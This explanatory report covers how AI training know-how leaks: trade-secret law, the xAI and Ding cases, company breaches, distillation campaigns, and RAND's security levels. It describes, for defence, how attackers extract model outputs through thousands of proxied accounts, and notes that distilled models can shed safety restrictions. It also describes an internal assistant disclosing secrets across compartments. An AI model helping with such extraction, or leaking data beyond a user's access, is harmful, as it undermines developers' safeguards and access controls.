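Without non-competes, California employers rely mainly on trade-secret law. Departing researchers may use their general skill and anything they could have learned from published work, but a specific secret formula remains protected even if they carry it only in memory. Misuse of a memorized secret is hard to prove because remembering a training setting leaves no record on a company's servers, as copying a file may.

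California courts also reject the theory that someone can be barred from a job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, courts may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions they place on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested these limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of recruiting employees to obtain secrets. As Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* recounts, xAI claimed that two employees had taken source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter. It did not claim that the recruiter had told them to.

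| Date | What Judge Rita Lin decided |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Dismissed the suit, but let xAI amend it |
| 9 March 2026 | Refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate |
| 15 June 2026 | Dismissed the amended suit for good |

Judge Lin wrote in the February order that xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI a pause to investigate because the company should have investigated before suing.

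The final version of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dealt largely with one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again and would have to appeal to continue the case.

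Under the June ruling, asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling doesn't make it lawful to use a secret that comes out in the conversation, but it means that an employer who wants to sue a rival needs stronger evidence than a departure and a suspicious interview. The best evidence is usually on the rival's computers.

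The ruling leaves open whether anything leaked, because Lin decided that xAI's allegations were too weak to proceed and no court weighed evidence about what the eight employees told OpenAI. She also did not decide xAI's separate suit against its former engineer, which concerns his own conduct. The cases are therefore useful evidence about what the law can stop, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often ideas move. Criminal cases against employees depend on different proof.

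### Attempts to hold researchers in place

Outside California, a company can pay a researcher not to work for rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its AI staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. The purpose is presumably to let their knowledge become outdated.

How well this works depends on how quickly others find the same methods. If rivals rediscover a given method at a constant rate of one per 12 months, as in the starting case, the chance that a particular rival has found it by the end of a researcher's leave is

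chance = 1 − e^(−months of leave ÷ 12)

By that calculation, 39% of the methods are no longer secret after six months, and 63% after a year. The rest are still secret when the researcher starts work. The researcher's skill remains almost fully current, except for whatever he or she missed in a fast-moving year.

American companies can also pay people to stay. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 research and engineering staff while Meta was recruiting aggressively. These bonuses may keep employees from leaving, but they don't affect what those employees tell friends at other companies.

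China has gone further, though much of the evidence comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports. These reports describe advice and restrictions for selected people, not a general ban on travel by AI researchers.

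According to InfoCom, Beijing now also has a formal rule that lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they violate export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. As described, the rule punishes people who have already broken the controls, whereas the reported limits on DeepSeek's staff apply to people who have not been accused of anything.

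Such measures protect China's methods as well as its supply of researchers, which makes sense if American companies now have things to learn from Chinese ones. But they also make it harder for the laboratories they protect to learn from American ones. Keeping a DeepSeek researcher away from a conference prevents him or her from revealing anything there, but also from hearing what American researchers let slip.

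## What court files and breach reports show about theft

In a criminal trial, prosecutors have to prove which files someone took and when, so trial records give more detail about theft than career histories or a lawsuit dismissed early. The most detailed record of a theft of AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The files he stole from Google covered chips and data-centre software, not methods for training models.

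### What Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He continued for about a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's count of what he took as 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Prosecutors classed 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The lower figure in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, "more than two thousand pages", may cover only those 105.

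During the same months, Ding was planning a career in China. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) opens with him pitching Zhisuan on stage in Beijing in November 2023, at an event run by the start-up investor MiraclePlus. A Zhisuan document from that month, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes from the indictment, proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was away, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google to make him appear to be at work.

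Google found the uploads only after it learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at the investor conference, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. About 18 months had passed since the first upload. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

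The stolen secrets described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors and a network card that speeds up traffic between machines. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. The last item comes closest to an algorithmic insight, because few organisations know how to split a training run across many chips. But it helps a developer run a large job, not decide what to train the model on or how to reward it.

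Chip designs are also of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to one Taiwanese company, as Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

The trial did not settle how useful the files were to anyone in China, because the jury could find that Ding stole the secrets without deciding whether they had helped him. Prosecutors argued that the files let him skip large parts of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but this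 does not show that the platform used Google's material.

The defence also argued that many of the documents weren't secrets, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them. The jury rejected this argument, but any of those people could have leaked the documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that an insight is harder to protect when more people need it for their jobs.

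### The intent requirement

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to 14 counts, charging two offences for each of seven categories of secret. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
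|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Jury, 29 January 2026 | Guilty on all seven | Guilty on all seven |
| Judge, after the trial | Let the verdict stand | Acquitted on all seven |

Economic espionage also covers a thief who knows the theft will benefit a foreign government, even if that government is not involved. Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that nobody could commit "espionage" unless a foreign state sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute contains no such condition, Courthouse News reported.

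Chhabria nevertheless had doubts about the espionage charges from early on. In April 2025 he told the lawyers that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the charges go to trial, and the jury took three hours to convict Ding on every count. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

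The espionage counts then failed because of the timing. Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023, but the evidence connecting him with the Chinese state came mostly from that autumn, when he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and hoped to work with two state-controlled organisations. Prosecutors argued that a jury could trace his plans back to May 2022. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, by which time he clearly had such plans. But Chhabria said they had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

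The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government and that nothing indicated Ding meant to hand secrets to an official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

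Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the seven theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes an earlier order in which Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

The acquittal therefore reflects what prosecutors could prove about one man's intentions in 2022 and early 2023. It is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government seeks American AI secrets. A thief's motive matters less for nonproliferation than it did in court, because a thief who only wants to get rich can deliver a secret to the same country as a spy.

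### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

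In 2020 a court sentenced Anthony Levandowski, an earlier thief of Google's secrets, to 18 months in prison for taking self-driving car technology to his next venture. If Dario Amodei is even roughly right that a few lines of code can be worth $100 million, sentences of this length will not deter everyone. The prospect of losing a well-paid career may be a stronger deterrent.

The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors face a demanding standard because Chhabria decided that no reasonable jury could have convicted Ding of espionage on the evidence it heard.

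On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets it punish foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had first used the law in February, against a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions on one MiraclePlus fund block its property and ban transactions with it, except for imports of goods, according to the listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

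The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody contacted it beforehand. No court has tested either account, and the department could impose sanctions without proving to a jury that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. This makes sanctions easier to obtain than a conviction, but also weaker evidence of what happened.

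### Breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mercor

An intrusion at OpenAI comes much closer to the theft of a training method. In 2023 an attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how it develops its technology, which Toner classes as algorithmic secrets. The New York Times, which first reported the intrusion in July 2024, said that OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, and that its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

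The public still doesn't know which methods the messages described, whether the attacker understood them, or whether anyone else received them. But the messaging platform was a sensible target. Toner notes that a thief could extract an algorithmic secret from one, and employees discussing a failed experiment there may write down what a finished paper leaves out.

The code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked to the public at the end of March 2026. It included a routine for corrupting models that other developers train to copy Anthropic's product. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), testimony to a congressional commission on China, mentions the leak in a single sentence. Andrew Lohn, who works with Toner at CSET, assumes that Chinese readers noticed the routine, but he offers no evidence of who studied the code or what they did with it.

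Source code for an assistant reveals how a company builds a product around its model, including some valuable know-how, but it does not include the code that trains the model. The most awkward loss may have been the defensive routine that contaminates Anthropic's outputs, because a developer who knows how it works can try to filter the contamination out.

In April 2026 hackers also took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American laboratories. Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models. A large collection of custom-made exercises may also show which skills the laboratories are trying to teach their models and how they define a good answer, so stolen data can reveal part of a training method.

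Lohn expects digital thieves to obtain more know-how in future, because companies are now writing down their procedures and institutional knowledge for AI agents to use. If an AI laboratory does the same with its research, some of its tacit knowledge will be in files that an intruder could copy.

He also thinks the motive for theft has grown. Anthropic has kept Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release, so a Chinese agency cannot buy access to find out what the model can do. But China's incentives are mixed. Lohn notes that its government blocks American AI services and has favoured domestic chips even when that meant shortages. He describes Chinese companies as competing to spread cheap, good-enough models, while American companies compete to build the most capable one. On that view, the newest secret training method matters less to Chinese developers than many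 Americans assume.

### Distillation

Most of the recent accusations of AI theft concern distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers introduced the original version in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers of language models now use the term for a simpler method, in which they send the teacher many questions and add its answers to the student's training data.

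Distillation is not inherently improper. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash versions, and academics often distil commercial models for research. American companies object when competitors distil their models to build rival products, which their terms of service forbid. People often count this kind of distillation as theft because the competitor takes, without permission, something that was costly to produce, and because the alleged campaigns relied on deception.

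Anthropic's report of February 2026 is the most detailed of the three that leading American companies released, according to Toner. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, its main model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how the three allegedly divided their attention:

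- **DeepSeek** concentrated on reasoning, and had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in reinforcement learning.
- **Moonshot AI** wanted examples of a model using tools and reasoning through tasks of many steps.
- **MiniMax** sought similar examples, above all in programming, and accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

Those totals leave roughly three million exchanges for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. The average account conducted about 670 exchanges (16 million divided by 24,000), which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The operators allegedly used commercial proxy services that mixed their requests with unrelated traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned some, others replaced them within hours.

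OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a House committee, claiming that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically and had hidden their access behind third-party services. Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

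Sixteen million exchanges are enough to matter. DeepSeek successfully distilled its own models' reasoning into one of Alibaba's models with a twentieth as many examples. The comparison is loose because not every exchange becomes a usable training example, and asking a model to grade an answer is different from asking it to write one. The figures count the companies' alleged requests and don't measure how much their models improved.

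In its paper on R1, DeepSeek denies that it deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, but this does not address what it allegedly did with Claude. Responding in October to the sanctions in the Ding case, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research and investment, and said it had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. This general denial did not address the claims about particular accounts.

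Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims either, because Anthropic holds the records. A company can see what its customers ask far more easily than who they are, especially when they connect through a proxy service. The accusation of large-scale distillation seems solid, since three competitors described it without relying on one another's data, and Toner considers the evidence strong. Tying particular requests to a particular company takes further evidence, which Anthropic would have to show to investigators or a court.

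### What distillation transfers

If a follower trains its own model on a million worked solutions from Claude, the model learns to produce solutions of that kind. The follower does not learn how Anthropic selected its training problems, scored answers or kept a long training run from breaking down. When Anthropic releases a better model, the follower has to collect answers again. If it had obtained that recipe instead, it could have applied it to its own next model and perhaps overtaken Anthropic.

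Toner makes the same distinction. A developer can't steal a whole model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building one, mainly the creation of training data. For example, if DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, as alleged, it would have had less need to build its own, though it would not have learned how Anthropic builds one.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. The Just Security article argues that Chinese efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone" and quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls distillation part of the reason for the rapid progress. The article concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Toner also accepts that distillation helps, but she thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor, and she told senators that Chinese scientists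 and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

Lohn and Just Security both put the gap between Chinese and American models at six or seven months. A fast follower would show such a gap whether it was copying outputs or reading papers, so the gap can't establish which happened. Publication records favour Toner's view. DeepSeek published its main reinforcement learning algorithm before OpenAI announced o1, and American researchers have since adopted Chinese training methods. Distilling an American model would not have produced those methods, but it could still have made the resulting models considerably better, so distillation and the laboratories' own research could both deserve credit.

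Dangerous capabilities can spread this way even if every algorithmic insight stays secret. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the teacher's ability but lose some of its safety restrictions. A ban on publishing training methods would not prevent distillation. The company selling access to the teacher has a better chance of stopping it if it checks who its customers are and looks for suspicious patterns, although Toner warns that stricter checks will also block legitimate users.

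### The American response to distillation

American law on distillation is unsettled. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether the practice violates the main statute against computer intrusion, the digital copyright act or the Economic Espionage Act. Trade-secret law is hard to apply because a company sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, which makes it hard to call them secret. But Toner mentions that a developer that used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might have acquired a trade secret by improper means. Breach of contract is easier to prove, but a judgment against a company in China is hard to enforce.

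The government had sided with the companies early. When R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Lohn thinks the bill may be weaker than its title suggests but could help make such campaigns explicitly illegal. Just Security's article calls for export restrictions on the three Chinese companies first, and full financial sanctions if they persist.

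Toner advised the committee against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could take money and attention from preventing intrusions and insider theft. She preferred steps that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit these exchanges because competitors who coordinate may violate antitrust law. Toner asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows.

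### Thefts that never become public

None of these cases shows a rival using a stolen training method in its model. Ding took hardware and data-centre secrets, and the OpenAI messages have been traced no further than the intruder. Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its training method, and xAI's civil suit against OpenAI ended before any court examined what information had been transferred. The lack of a demonstrated case is only limited reassurance, because such a theft would be very hard to prove. The thief's employer would have no reason to publish the method, and if it did, it could claim to have discovered the method independently.

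Ding was also unusually easy to catch. He copied thousands of pages, stored them in an account on Google's cloud service and promoted his plans on stage. Even so, Google, his employer, took about 18 months to notice. Someone who had only memorized a formula would have been much harder to catch.

Companies that detect a theft do not always disclose it. OpenAI kept the intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year. A company that reports a theft risks alarming customers and investors, and if the case goes to trial, it has to defend its own security in court. Part of Ding's trial dealt with Google's confusing confidentiality labels.

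Companies and prosecutors also have reasons to publicise alleged theft. An AI company that accuses Chinese rivals of copying can use the accusation to explain away their success and ask for government protection. Prosecutors have reason to present their cases as important. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict included an FBI official's claim that Ding had stolen secrets "on behalf of China's government", but the judge later found that the evidence did not support this claim. China also has an interest in denying theft.

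The number of known cases therefore says little about the number of thefts. If every theft had the same chance of becoming public, the total would be roughly

thefts = publicly known thefts ÷ share of thefts that become public

If we count the OpenAI intrusion as the one publicly known theft of training know-how, our best guess at the total depends on what share of such thefts become public. The total would be two if half do, and a hundred if one in a hundred does. Court files and breach reports don't give that share, so they are consistent with theft being either rare or rampant. We therefore can't use them to estimate the leak rate, which we would need to calculate how long a secret lasts.

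Better reporting could narrow the range. Lohn suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency might be able to order AI developers to report breaches, as another agency already directs the security of pipelines and railways. Toner wants the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for evidence such as messages in which Chinese companies plan to acquire American technology. Confidential breach reports would not inform the public, but officials could compare what laboratories had lost with what rivals were trying to get. They would still miss any theft that the victim had not noticed if the thief had also left no written record of it.

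## What surveys and expert estimates say about leaks and secrecy

Court files and breach reports cover only leaks that somebody noticed. Researchers can also estimate how quickly secrets leak by asking the people who keep them. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of this kind, using data from 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries.

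Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and generally learned the details of the product or process itself within about a year. In AI, the decision might be to bet on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the details would be the training recipe.

The earlier calculation of how long a secret lasts assumed one leak every 24 months and one rediscovery every 12 months, which gave an average of eight months of exclusivity. If leaks instead occur every 12 months, as Mansfield's survey might suggest, the average falls to six months, and ending all leaks would add six months instead of four. This use of the survey is rough because Mansfield's firms reported when rivals generally had the information, not when the first rival got it, and some rivals may have learned the details by buying the product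 and taking it apart.

### Why engineers tell their rivals

Engineers sometimes deliberately share know-how with other companies. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded proprietary know-how with other producers, including direct competitors. He had added the eleventh, Quanex, because other firms told him it behaved differently.

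Typically, an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference. The second engineer usually helped and expected a favour in return, but he kept the answer to himself if it was vital to his company. Some companies even trained a competitor's workers for free.

One minimill worked out how to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. (A ton of ordinary wire rod cost a minimill about $284 to produce.) It kept the technique to itself for several years, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

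The steel minimills offered valuable know-how only to people who could offer some back. If AI researchers behave the same way, know-how will pass mainly between the leading laboratories, and a developer with nothing to trade will get it late. That would help a nonproliferation regime only a little, because the minimills could not control what their trading partners told others. It is also unclear whether the steel industry is a good guide to AI, because von Hippel heard that such trading was widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among companies that make parts from powdered metal.

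AI methods may leak faster than manufacturing methods, because some can be explained in a short conversation and California law lets researchers move freely between competitors. But customers and equipment suppliers who toured the minimills could see what had changed, whereas chatbot users can't see how the developer trained the model. Manufacturers may also have become more careful since Mansfield's survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, a later survey of American manufacturers, found that they relied on secrecy for new products much more than they had in the early 1980s.

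The same delay is also worth more in AI than in steelmaking, where few companies can have gained a comparable advantage. A year of secrecy can triple an AI company's effective compute relative to its rivals'.

### How far behind an outsider is

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a more recent estimate in May 2026. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck Shlegeris and Anders, tries to quantify what an outsider misses. The judgement is that of Shlegeris, who drafted the post.

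He compares the private information he would get as an employee of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months from now, including rumours. He estimates that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

Shlegeris reached this figure by considering what insiders know about safety work, the capabilities of new models, and algorithms, and then making an overall guess. He reports that the company employees he asked gave a similar median answer, but does not say how many he asked. He would like somebody to do a proper survey.

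Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is an estimate of how far behind an outsider is overall, not of how long a secret lasts. An outsider could wait a year to learn of an important method and still be only 2.5 months behind, because so much else is public. Shlegeris is an unusually well-informed outsider because he talks to laboratory staff all the time, and some researchers spontaneously tell him things that look like important commercial secrets. His estimate therefore includes the benefit of leaks, and somebody without his contacts would be further behind. These disclosures are direct evidence that secrets get out, but he does not say how often they happen.

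He considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge, for two reasons. He doubts that companies have many great secrets, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks that most advances in architecture and algorithms make little difference to safety questions. Only the first reason bears on proliferation, because a method can be irrelevant to safety research and still help a rival build a better model. The post acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with open-weight models, whose developers probably distilled other companies' models. These developers' methods may therefore be further behind than their models' test scores suggest.

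Buck and Anders list three exceptions:

- **Model size and data.** Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew that developers should train on more data for a given model size before DeepMind published the finding in 2022.
- **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed.
- **The limits of that approach.** OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains.

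The finding about data could have reached three companies through leaks, independent rediscovery or the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The date for o1 is more informative. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, but 14 months after November 2023. By Cottier's dating, DeepMind also produced Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. Both 14-month intervals fall within Mansfield's range for development decisions, though two famous cases are a small sample.

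Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning for reasoning. If that is true, a laboratory can misjudge which of its methods are still secret, which makes it harder to decide what to protect.

He expects the outsider's disadvantage to shrink in the short term, as competition makes companies release models sooner. It could grow again if one company pulled far ahead by using AI to do its research, because that company would be under less pressure to release anything and the gossip might stop.

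### RAND's workshop

For RAND's study of how to secure algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security experts how attackers could get those insights. They consulted 20 people, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. They also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The participants included four security engineers, four security executives, three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people) and only one expert in AI research.

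The study identifies 44 routes by which an insight could get out, in nine categories:

| Category | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 |
| Misusing legitimate credentials | 3 |
| Undermining access controls | 2 |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 |
| Weaknesses specific to AI systems | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 7 |
| Surveillance and access to data or networks | 9 |
| Physical access | 9 |
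| Supply chain | 4 |

For each route, the experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether attackers of a given strength could use it and whether defences could reduce the risk. RAND's team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared the attackers' and defenders' scores to get a "gap score", which it used to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

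A score made from yes-or-no answers mostly measures agreement. If all 20 experts considered one attack barely possible, while 12 considered another easy and eight considered it impossible, the first would presumably get the higher score. Readers can't check how often this happened, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores is about compartmentalization and contains no scores.

The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also worried about employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. This fits von Hippel's findings, although the minimill engineers he studied knew what they were giving away. The experts also judged that even the weakest attackers could use several routes, mainly because of careless staff and poor procedures.

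A newer concern is that a company's internal AI assistant may have access to all of the company's code, and could reveal one team's secrets to an employee who has no permission to see them. Dividing secrets among teams will not achieve much if every team uses the same assistant.

The ratings describe what attackers could do. They can help a company decide what to fix, but they do not measure how often leaks happen, which remains unknown.

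### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget | Changes to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur working for days | Up to $1,000 | Very few |
| 2 | One professional working for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
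| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | No personal devices for research, clear desks, spot checks |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support working for a year | Up to $10 million | Travel limits, searches on leaving, two people to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support working for years | Up to $1 billion | No remote work, one compartment per person, perhaps housing on site |

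(The budgets describe outside attackers. An insider at level 3 has far less money but much better access.)

The levels are cumulative and are based on expert judgement and ratings rather than trials against real attackers. The study claims only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" highest-priority operations.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good ordinary security, and RAND thinks many leading developers may already meet them. Shlegeris's description of AI companies in 2026 sounds roughly like level 2. He says they compartmentalize some information, but a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

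Level 3 resembles the practice of defence contractors. Companies label documents by sensitivity, ban removable storage, screen new employees and monitor their networks for unusual behaviour. Researchers would notice the difference, but their jobs would still be recognisable.

At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their papers and social media, and lets them work remotely only from approved places. They must also take holidays, so that a substitute might notice any misuse. At level 5, the company makes no exceptions to the rules, even to help restore systems that are down.

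Level 5 would also restrict a laboratory's best methods to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. American laboratories depend heavily on researchers from abroad, including many who studied in China. A laboratory at level 5 would have to keep these researchers away from its most valuable work unless they could obtain clearance, and some might then leave to work elsewhere.

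A company can choose different levels for insights and for model weights, such as level 2 for insights and level 4 for weights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Strict protection disrupts research less when it covers only weights, since researchers can keep talking to each other. The higher levels take years to prepare because they need special buildings, vetted staff and checked suppliers. RAND therefore advises any company that may want them to start early, and doubts that all the measures are possible without government help.

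### One question about a training recipe

RAND illustrates compartmentalization with an invented example. Dr Chen works on training data at an AI company and has to decide which data to prioritize. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less compute, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

Without any compartmentalization, Chen messages a colleague on another team, who pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs such exchanges, but Chen, or an intruder who takes over any employee's account, can still open the other team's files and read everything in them.

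At level 2, Chen has to ask her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe, which Chen does not need. This relies on managers to judge well what she needs to know.

At level 3, each team's secrets form a compartment with its own codeword and nondisclosure agreement. A member of another team writes a summary that reveals none of the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. The system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between the two compartments before.

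At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a unique marker so the company can trace a leak. The compartments also use separate encryption keys, so someone who controlled every server in Chen's compartment still could not read the other team's files.

At level 5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. An administrator without clearance to see technical content passes on her question. Two researchers in a separate building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place.

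The example shows how much harder each level makes the attacker's job, but not how long Chen waits for her answer. At level 5, she presumably has to repeat the whole process for a follow-up question. The example is also an easy case for compartmentalization, because Chen already knows that the recipe exists and what to ask about it. Researchers also learn from chance remarks about problems they had not connected with their own, and strict compartments would prevent most of those conversations.

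The summary may not be harmless either. If it reveals that a cheap kind of data makes training twice as efficient, it is itself a valuable insight and short enough for Chen to remember.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. They also agreed that companies need to compartmentalize information to protect insights, and that insiders and spies who work through people are among the main risks.

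Participants from the intelligence world mostly thought that physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, was essential against foreign states. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. The disagreement may reflect the two groups' different career experience. Nobody has published a count of AI secrets lost for lack of such protection that could settle it.

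The measures that would most disrupt research were highly controversial. Supporters and critics of strict security generally agreed that it would disrupt research and that weaker security would not stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the disruption.

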